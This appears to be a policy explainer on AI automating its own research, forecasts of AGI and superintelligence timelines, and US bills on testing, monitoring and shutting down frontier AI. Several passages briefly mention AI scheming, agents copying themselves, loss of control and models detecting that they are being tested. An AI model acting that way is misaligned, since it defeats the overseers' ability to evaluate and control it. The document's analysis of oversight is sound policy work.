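On September 6 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's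 results on real research tasks were flat.

Google's public position is vaguer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it uses AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This leaves unclear whether AI leads the company's research or mostly tidies up code.

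Outside tests have had mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished work for a leading conference and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two projects, though repeating one with an OpenAI model gave a similar result. In a separate case, an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. At present, people seem to be needed most for deciding which research is worth doing and whether the results are any good.

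### The yardsticks outside the companies

METR produces the best-known independent measure, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In Anthropic's account of these results, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

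The latest values are hard to interpret. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so a newer model's horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Older values have also changed. METR's January 2026 table, which used a revised set of tasks, put Sonnet 3.7's horizon at only an hour, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

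The rate of growth is also disputed. The horizon doubled about every seven months in the early years. Anthropic now says it doubles every four months, while METR's January table gives a doubling time of about three months since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3, 8 and 17, respectively.

Even a firm measurement of faster AI progress would not show that AI caused the speedup. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code then, so automated research is very unlikely to have caused the change. Epoch points to reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step. A separate Epoch analysis found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check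 the answer. It found none on a fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

If AI progress has accelerated more recently, Mythos Preview is the strongest sign of it. The article title *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* refers to its lead over a model released two months earlier. Anthropic estimated that its own version of the index was rising 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it took as the point where the trend changed. Naam recalculated the jump from public scores and found a smaller one, though his method may have errors of its own. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated, because Mythos was a single model and its lead might come from an unusually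 large amount of training compute that the company could not keep increasing.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers tried to estimate the strength of the loop itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the product of three numbers:

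return to research × research gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. For the return to research they use 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last number they use 6.5, from the historical link between computing power and Epoch's index. They have almost no evidence on the middle number, so they calculate how large it must be for the product to reach 1. The answer is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

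They then compare this with the 16 points that Claude gained between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Early in 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If staff had become four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 was released, each point would correspond to a 9 percent gain in productivity. The same calculation gives lower figures for METR's survey of technical workers.

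| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Where the figure comes from | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | METR survey, low end | 2% |
| 2 times | METR survey, high end | 4% |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff's own estimate | 9% |
| about 9 times | needed for the loop to sustain itself | 15% |

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop looks clearly too weak over this period. But an average over 16 points doesn't show when the gains arrived. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

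They also give reasons to doubt it. Better algorithms have so far arrived alongside bigger training runs, and some of them help only at large scale, so a company with better ideas and the same chips might soon stop making progress. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one to almost nothing, overall efficiency nearly doubles, but progress then stops until somebody improves the other. They call this a growth spurt. Anthropic has run into a similar bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

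AI might also get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at everything else. That would be a feedback loop, but it would fall short of superintelligence. Politics may interfere too. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Favaro and Clark partly answer this by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant insights. They say most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Models might also acquire judgment about which problems matter, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. But Claude still has far to go, since in Favaro and Clark's own test it usually did worse than researchers who had chosen well.

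### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan's paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. At least four of the 22 have testified to Congress. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Their claim is more cautious than the title may suggest. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and they say preliminary evidence suggests that this *could* set off an explosion. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They base this on an earlier version of the work by Cunningham and his co-authors, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

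Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce might be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they say could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI reserves no capacity for customers.

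They name four obstacles: ideas get harder to find, computing power or data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They have numbers mainly for the first. Central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research, and self-improvement accelerates when *r* is above 1. If AI took over all the research today, the average of these estimates implies that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

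The estimates of *r* come from the skeptical essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In two of the three fields the range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates may be too high because they date from years when computing power was also growing fast. They may be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Small differences matter a great deal here. If *r* were 1.9 and not the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, their threshold would fall from 15 to about 8 percent per point, just under the 9 percent implied by the Anthropic poll. (The two papers define research effort differently, so this is only a rough comparison.)

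The evidence on computing power is mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they need it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor. Pachocki and Clark, whose employers hold the data, put their names to this proposal.

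*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a workshop the center held in July 2025. Some experts saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but they thought it plausible enough to justify preparing for it.

### Four statements from Congress

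Jim Banks's May 2026 letter, which warned about AI that outperforms human researchers, holds up best. Chan and colleagues reached much the same view four months later, and Banks did not claim that such AI already existed.

Nathaniel Moran said in June 2025 that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. He was largely right about carrying out research, since Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research work 14 months later, but less right if he meant that AI would decide what to research.

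At a hearing in September 2025, Eric Burlison both overstated and understated AI self-improvement. He read out I. J. Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, a claim that Cunningham and colleagues single out as mistaken. He then compared AI to the tractor. The comparison fits reports from Anthropic's engineers that each of them now directs far more work than before, but it leaves out that AI does a quarter of the work of designing its successor.

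Nancy Mace, who chaired that hearing, said Elon Musk expected AI to be able to build its own successors as early as 2026. With less than a month of the year left, no public evidence supports that date. Anthropic found no area of its research in August where Claude worked entirely alone, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities. Neither company is required to disclose any change.

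## How soon do legislators and forecasters expect it?

No member of Congress seems to have said publicly when they expect superintelligence, or AI that builds its own successors. Two witnesses who testified in September 2026 thought AI could take over AI research by about the end of 2028. An expert survey from that spring puts AI that matches top professionals around 2050. The gap is partly because the dates refer to different events, but forecasters also disagree about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that matches top professionals.

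### The dates Congress has heard

A few members have come close to naming a date. In 2025 Nancy Mace only repeated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would build its own successors in 2026. In an op-ed, Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans, but gave no year. Elizabeth Warren sounded the most urgent. After hearing Hinton at the closed briefing on September 16, she said people were in the last few minutes in which they could gain meaningful control over AI agents that had begun to copy themselves. SBS's Korean report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) cites NBC News for the remark and names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican in the room.

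Witnesses and invited experts have been more specific. The last column gives the calendar date that each estimate implies.

| Who | When | What the estimate is about | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | November 2016 | General AI | 2026 to 2116 |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | Human-level AI | Years or decades away |
| William Saunders | September 2024 | AGI | As early as 2027 |
| Jack Clark | June 2025 | "Powerful AI", like a country of geniuses in a data center | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
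| Samuel Hammond | September 2025 | AI that can build its own successors | This decade, perhaps 2029 |
| David Krueger | April 2026 | AI vastly smarter than people | About 2031 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | The end of Congress's time to act | About September 2027 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Possibly by September 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Even chance by the end of 2028 |

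Asked after the briefing how long lawmakers had, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He was talking about the time left to put safeguards in place. He gave no date of his own for superintelligence, and said only that predictions had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now spoke of a few years. SBS's headline makes a stronger claim, that people will probably lose control within a year if there are no safeguards. None of this was testimony. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that nobody at the briefing spoke under oath or kept a transcript, and that Hinton gave his estimate to reporters afterwards.

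The even chance Kokotajlo gave the senators applies only to automated research. In his opening statement, he gave no date for superintelligence, which by his definition must also be faster and cheaper than the best humans.

Of the central estimates in the table, Clark's gives the earliest date, and the first half of the period it covers is almost over. In August, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, which is well short of a "country of geniuses."

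### What the surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For this survey, AGI meant a system that anyone can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

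The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and in what year that would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent and the year at 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80 percent, but gave 2047 as the year.

Anyone who quotes "2050" alone drops the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional even-odds year is probably in the late 2050s. (This is only a rough guide, because medians don't multiply neatly.)

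*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticized the wording of an earlier question, which asked panelists to predict what other panelists would say. The institute then changed how its report described the answers. A commenter partly defended the question, arguing that asking about other people's views can make respondents more candid. However, experts may not agree that something has happened until years afterward.

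Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences gave an earlier date. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024, they gave even odds of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, are earlier still. In late July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass four tests, including a text conversation with a judge and a video game. The site's median for its "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car, was October 2032.

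The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, gives no date and treats a plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the views of five kinds of expert. It found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

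### From 2027 to 2034 and back

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, AI codes autonomously in 2027 and superintelligence follows soon after. In January 2026 the group moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

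Three months later the AI Futures Project had reversed direction and shortened its timelines. Kokotajlo's personal median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August he gave even odds that AI would take over the whole research process before 2029, the figure he presented to the Senate.

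On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the closest look outsiders have had at the speed of a company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, although Anthropic's staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

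Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That level of ability is close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

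They used several methods to reach their estimate of 2027. The simplest extends the recent improvement in "research taste" (judgment about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extending the productivity growth reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. A more elaborate method keeps only the simulated futures from the group's own computer model that match METR's finding, and their median is February 2027.

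The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's figures, and Claude itself graded the automation index. The productivity reports come largely from informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, and METR considered such polls very weak evidence. The last method keeps only the few simulated futures that the group had thought very unlikely in August. If the model was wrong about the past three months, those futures may be a poor guide to the next three. Lifland and colleagues say they could not firmly establish why the model's forecast was wrong, and that they published quickly and may have made errors.

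METR's finding also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and said it had no confidence in that conclusion. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, though he found it hard to say by how much, and he relayed METR's view that the pace could rise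 further by default.

The forecast depends heavily on where the true speedup falls in METR's range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the true figure is 1.3, he was about right and the case for 2027 loses most of its new support. If it is 3, even the November forecast may be too slow.

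| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts, conference researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science goes on without major disruption |
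| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including a physical task | October 2032 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| OpenAI | Since October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |

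### Why the dates differ

The early dates are mostly about automating AI research and the late ones about matching people across the whole economy, so a person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050. If returns to research (*r*) are low, a company might automate its laboratory and still need decades to produce an AI that can outperform good lawyers, architects and managers. If returns are high, the gap might be a year or less. Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates may instead disagree about *r*, or about how much chips will limit progress.

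The institute's definition of AGI also pushes the forecast date later, because it requires the AI to be commercially available. If a company built a superintelligence in 2029 and used it only to design the next one, AGI would not yet exist under the survey's rules. Senator Jim Banks worries about this case and wants the government to oversee models that companies never release.

Some of the dates are goals, conditional forecasts or proposals rather than simple predictions. Sam Altman called March 2028 an "internal goal" and conceded that OpenAI might miss it. The company now says it is "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody slows down on purpose, yet by November OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all backed Dario Amodei's call to do so. If they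 keep their word, the date could pass without showing that the forecast was wrong. In July Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed 2040 as a target, not a forecast. They want companies and governments to delay superintelligence until then by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power more widely, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

The forecasters also have different information and interests. Most conference researchers do not work at the leading companies, and the AI Impacts respondents answered before Claude Code existed. Staff at the companies see unreleased models, but Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about fast progress. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, so an early date helps its case. But its members may want a pause because they expect an early date, and the group did publish the much later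 dates in January.

### How past forecasts have erred

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of several groups, including his own as a member of the institute's panel, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The score had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, again well above average, but the models had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

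The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. In the spring survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about three and a half hours 80 percent of the time, up from an hour and a half. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes.

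The biggest surprise came in mathematics, where the conference researchers' median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to validate it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

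Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public did worst, AI experts somewhat better, and company leaders best, although the leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Clark's estimate of about 18 months would become a range from late 2026 to late 2029.

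Todd mostly scored forecasts of computer-graded tests and financial figures, and accuracy on those doesn't carry over neatly to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that language models had beaten people at a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 and were still useless for most tasks. It argued that METR's trend line revealed little about AGI and was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend then sped up, which weakens the second claim, but the first still holds. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, a question that matters a great deal to legislators, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

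Over a longer period, expert forecasts have shifted toward earlier dates. In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters gave about a 20 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The institute's superforecasters now give about 40 percent by 2047, on a different and arguably harder test. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected gradual progress, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In an interview reported by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that people who predict deep learning is about to hit a wall have a terrible record. But his own group was too pessimistic about the pace in August and, if its November forecast is right, in January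 as well, which is a reason to distrust any single date, including the latest one.

### Acting without a reliable date

A legislator needs to estimate the chance that automated research arrives before a law could take effect, which doesn't require deciding whose date is right. She can discount the boldest forecast heavily and still get a figure worth worrying about. Suppose she gives Lifland and colleagues a one-in-five chance of having the right approach, takes their "likely" to mean only 50 percent, and assumes that otherwise automated research won't arrive in 2027. The chance that it arrives that year is then 10 percent.

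After Hinton's briefing, Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to people would be enough for Congress to take it seriously, though he doubted that Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. At a 10 percent chance, acting early is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than ten times the cost of acting. At 1 percent, the harm has to be more than a hundred times the cost. If the law would remove only a tenth of the danger, these multiples rise to a hundred and a thousand.

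Human extinction is a severe enough harm to meet any of these thresholds. The weakness of this argument is that it would justify nearly any measure, even a useless one, at nearly any probability, so the case for a given bill depends on whether it would work.

The best reason for Congress to hurry is that it may not get a clear warning in time. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of developing its successors as soon as the summer of 2027. Progress might then run at 2 to 20 times today's speed. He concludes that any rules to delay or slow this must be in place within three to six months, or nine at the most, which is less time than Congress usually needs to pass a bill, let alone bring it into force. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the companies hold most of it, and in August the forecasters who follow them most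 closely gave November's figures less than a 4 percent chance.

One argument against legislating on these forecasts is that they change often. In January 2026 the most alarmed group in the field was telling Congress, in effect, that it had until 2034. A statute written that month might have set milestones for the wrong decade, and one written now could make the opposite mistake. Congress would also be relying on evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Delaying AI also has drawbacks. Rand Paul of Kentucky has objected that even a law on shutdown mechanisms could hurt innovation, and 57.5 percent of the institute's experts expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

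The objection is stronger against a pause than against reporting requirements. A pause of several years would sacrifice a lot if AGI is coming in 2050 but could be well worth it if research becomes automated in 2027, so the case for one depends heavily on the date. Requiring companies to report how fast their research is speeding up would be a small burden in either case, and it would give Congress firmer evidence for its forecasts than a redacted report and a poll of the staff.

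## Which bills would let the government monitor or shut down such systems?

Three bipartisan bills would each give the government some of these powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would put the largest models through testing at the Energy Department. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act of August 2026 would let federal evaluators ask how much of a new model's development was done by AI, but only at companies that sign a testing agreement. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass it, but the bill probably would not have covered that breach.

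### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. They complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to open a testing program within 90 days for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's design on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

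The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and scheming. It also covers "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which laboratory tests could not easily detect. The developer would get a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no standard that a system must meet. A company that had handed over everything required could still release a model after the department found that it schemes.

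The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. The system can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives. It can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks". It also has the potential to change or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The second condition is less demanding than the researchers' definition and fits AGI better. The third makes self-improvement part of the definition, so a machine that outperformed every human expert but could not alter itself would not count.

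The bill would not forbid building such a system. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not let the department take over a company, and Congress would have to pass another law to allow that. Within 360 days, the program would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The plan would have to analyze, among other things, how well the tested systems can automate AI development. The program would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the bill became law in early 2027, the first plan would be due in early 2028, by which time forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

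*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the bill but says it should also require disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a model internally. The criticism is fair, though the bill goes further than the post implies. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and developers must answer the department's requests even before they release a model. But the department would have to know what to ask about, and a company might argue that a model it kept for its own research was not built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the definition requires.

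The computing threshold could also become outdated. At the recent pace of software progress, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about a third of that next year. If AI doubled that pace, the figure would fall to a ninth. The leading companies would probably still be covered because they keep making their training runs bigger, but a smaller company could stay below the threshold and build a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after both chambers and the president approved it. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

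### Asking how much of the work AI did

Only one of the three bills was written specifically about self-improvement. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on August 27, 2026, and it went to the House science committee, according to the bill-tracking site OurCongress (*H.R. 10180*). MeriTalk cites a press release of August 29, and Harrigan's office published *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* on August 31.

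*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, presents the bill as a response to "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed. The signatories wanted tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but the bill would only help the government monitor it. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating research.

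The draft text, U.S. Congress' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), gives the job to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the sponsors expect CAISI to do it. The director would track trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to conduct AI research on their own. Every federal test of a frontier model before release would have to cover that ability. And the director could not sign a testing agreement unless it obliged the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build the model. The text gives three examples of what evaluators could ask for:

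- a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI did without human review
- a description of how the developer arrived at that estimate

The bill would place no obligations on a company without a testing agreement. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung as companies that have agreed to show the authorities new tools before release. Since the bill restricts only what the director may sign, their existing agreements would apparently continue unchanged until renewal. A company that disliked the new condition could then legally decline to renew, and CAISI would also lose access to its models. Refusing would be awkward for companies whose leaders signed the staff statement.

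Anthropic gives the best idea of what a request might yield, since it publishes the share of its AI research that Claude leads (26 percent in August). Evaluators could ask for that index if it counts as a metric kept in the ordinary course of business, but the headline number is already public. The breakdown by task would be more useful, because it would show whether Claude leads the hard parts of the work or mainly the easy ones. Evaluators could probably ask for the breakdown too, since the bill's examples are not a complete list. However, the request covers only work on the model under evaluation, and Anthropic's index covers model development across the company, so Anthropic would have to recalculate the figure or offer the general one.

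The estimate of work done "without human review" would be harder to interpret because the bill does not define "review." Anthropic found no research that Claude did entirely alone, so it could truthfully answer zero. But Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so if review means that a person read the result, the answer might be a large share.

The description of the method may be the most useful of the three items because evaluators can use it to judge how far to trust a company's number.

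A company that keeps no index would have less to disclose, and the bill does not clearly require it to start measuring, so the most careful companies would reveal the most. A company could also avoid the request by never submitting a model for testing. If it did submit a model that a secret in-house model had helped build, the evaluators could ask about that help, which they cannot do now.

### A number that a law could use

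If Congress wanted to go further and restrict a company once its AI was improving itself too fast, the law would need a threshold that meant the same thing at every company and that an outsider could check. No existing measure meets both conditions.

The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of the pace of research. The share of research that AI leads is more relevant but easy to manipulate. On Anthropic's scale, whether AI leads a task or does it under close direction depends largely on how detailed the instructions are. An engineer might move a task down a level by adding a page of detail to her instructions, without doing any more of the work.

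The speed of progress is probably the quantity that matters most, and it is also the hardest to measure. Suppose a statute set the limit at a doubling of the pace, which is Davidson's early warning sign. Anthropic would have reached that limit by METR's central estimate if the statute counted every cause of faster progress, but would not have reached it if the statute counted only the contribution of AI, which the AI Futures Project put at about 1.7 times. In either case the company's lawyers could point to the lower end of METR's range, and a judge would have to decide whether the government could restrict a company on that evidence.

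This objection is strong against a fixed trigger but much weaker against the Whitesides-Harrigan bill, which imposes no penalty at any level. A regulator can learn from a flawed figure if the company calculates it the same way each time and explains the method. Evaluators could also test a model's research ability without relying on the company's records, though the results could be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. Better measures are unlikely to appear until outsiders see the companies' data.

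OpenAI's June blueprint would make a stronger CAISI the government's main body for testing frontier models and "measuring recursive self-improvement", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI cannot yet do this work with its present budget and no permanent director. The blueprint would also override state AI laws.

### The power to order a shutdown

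Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

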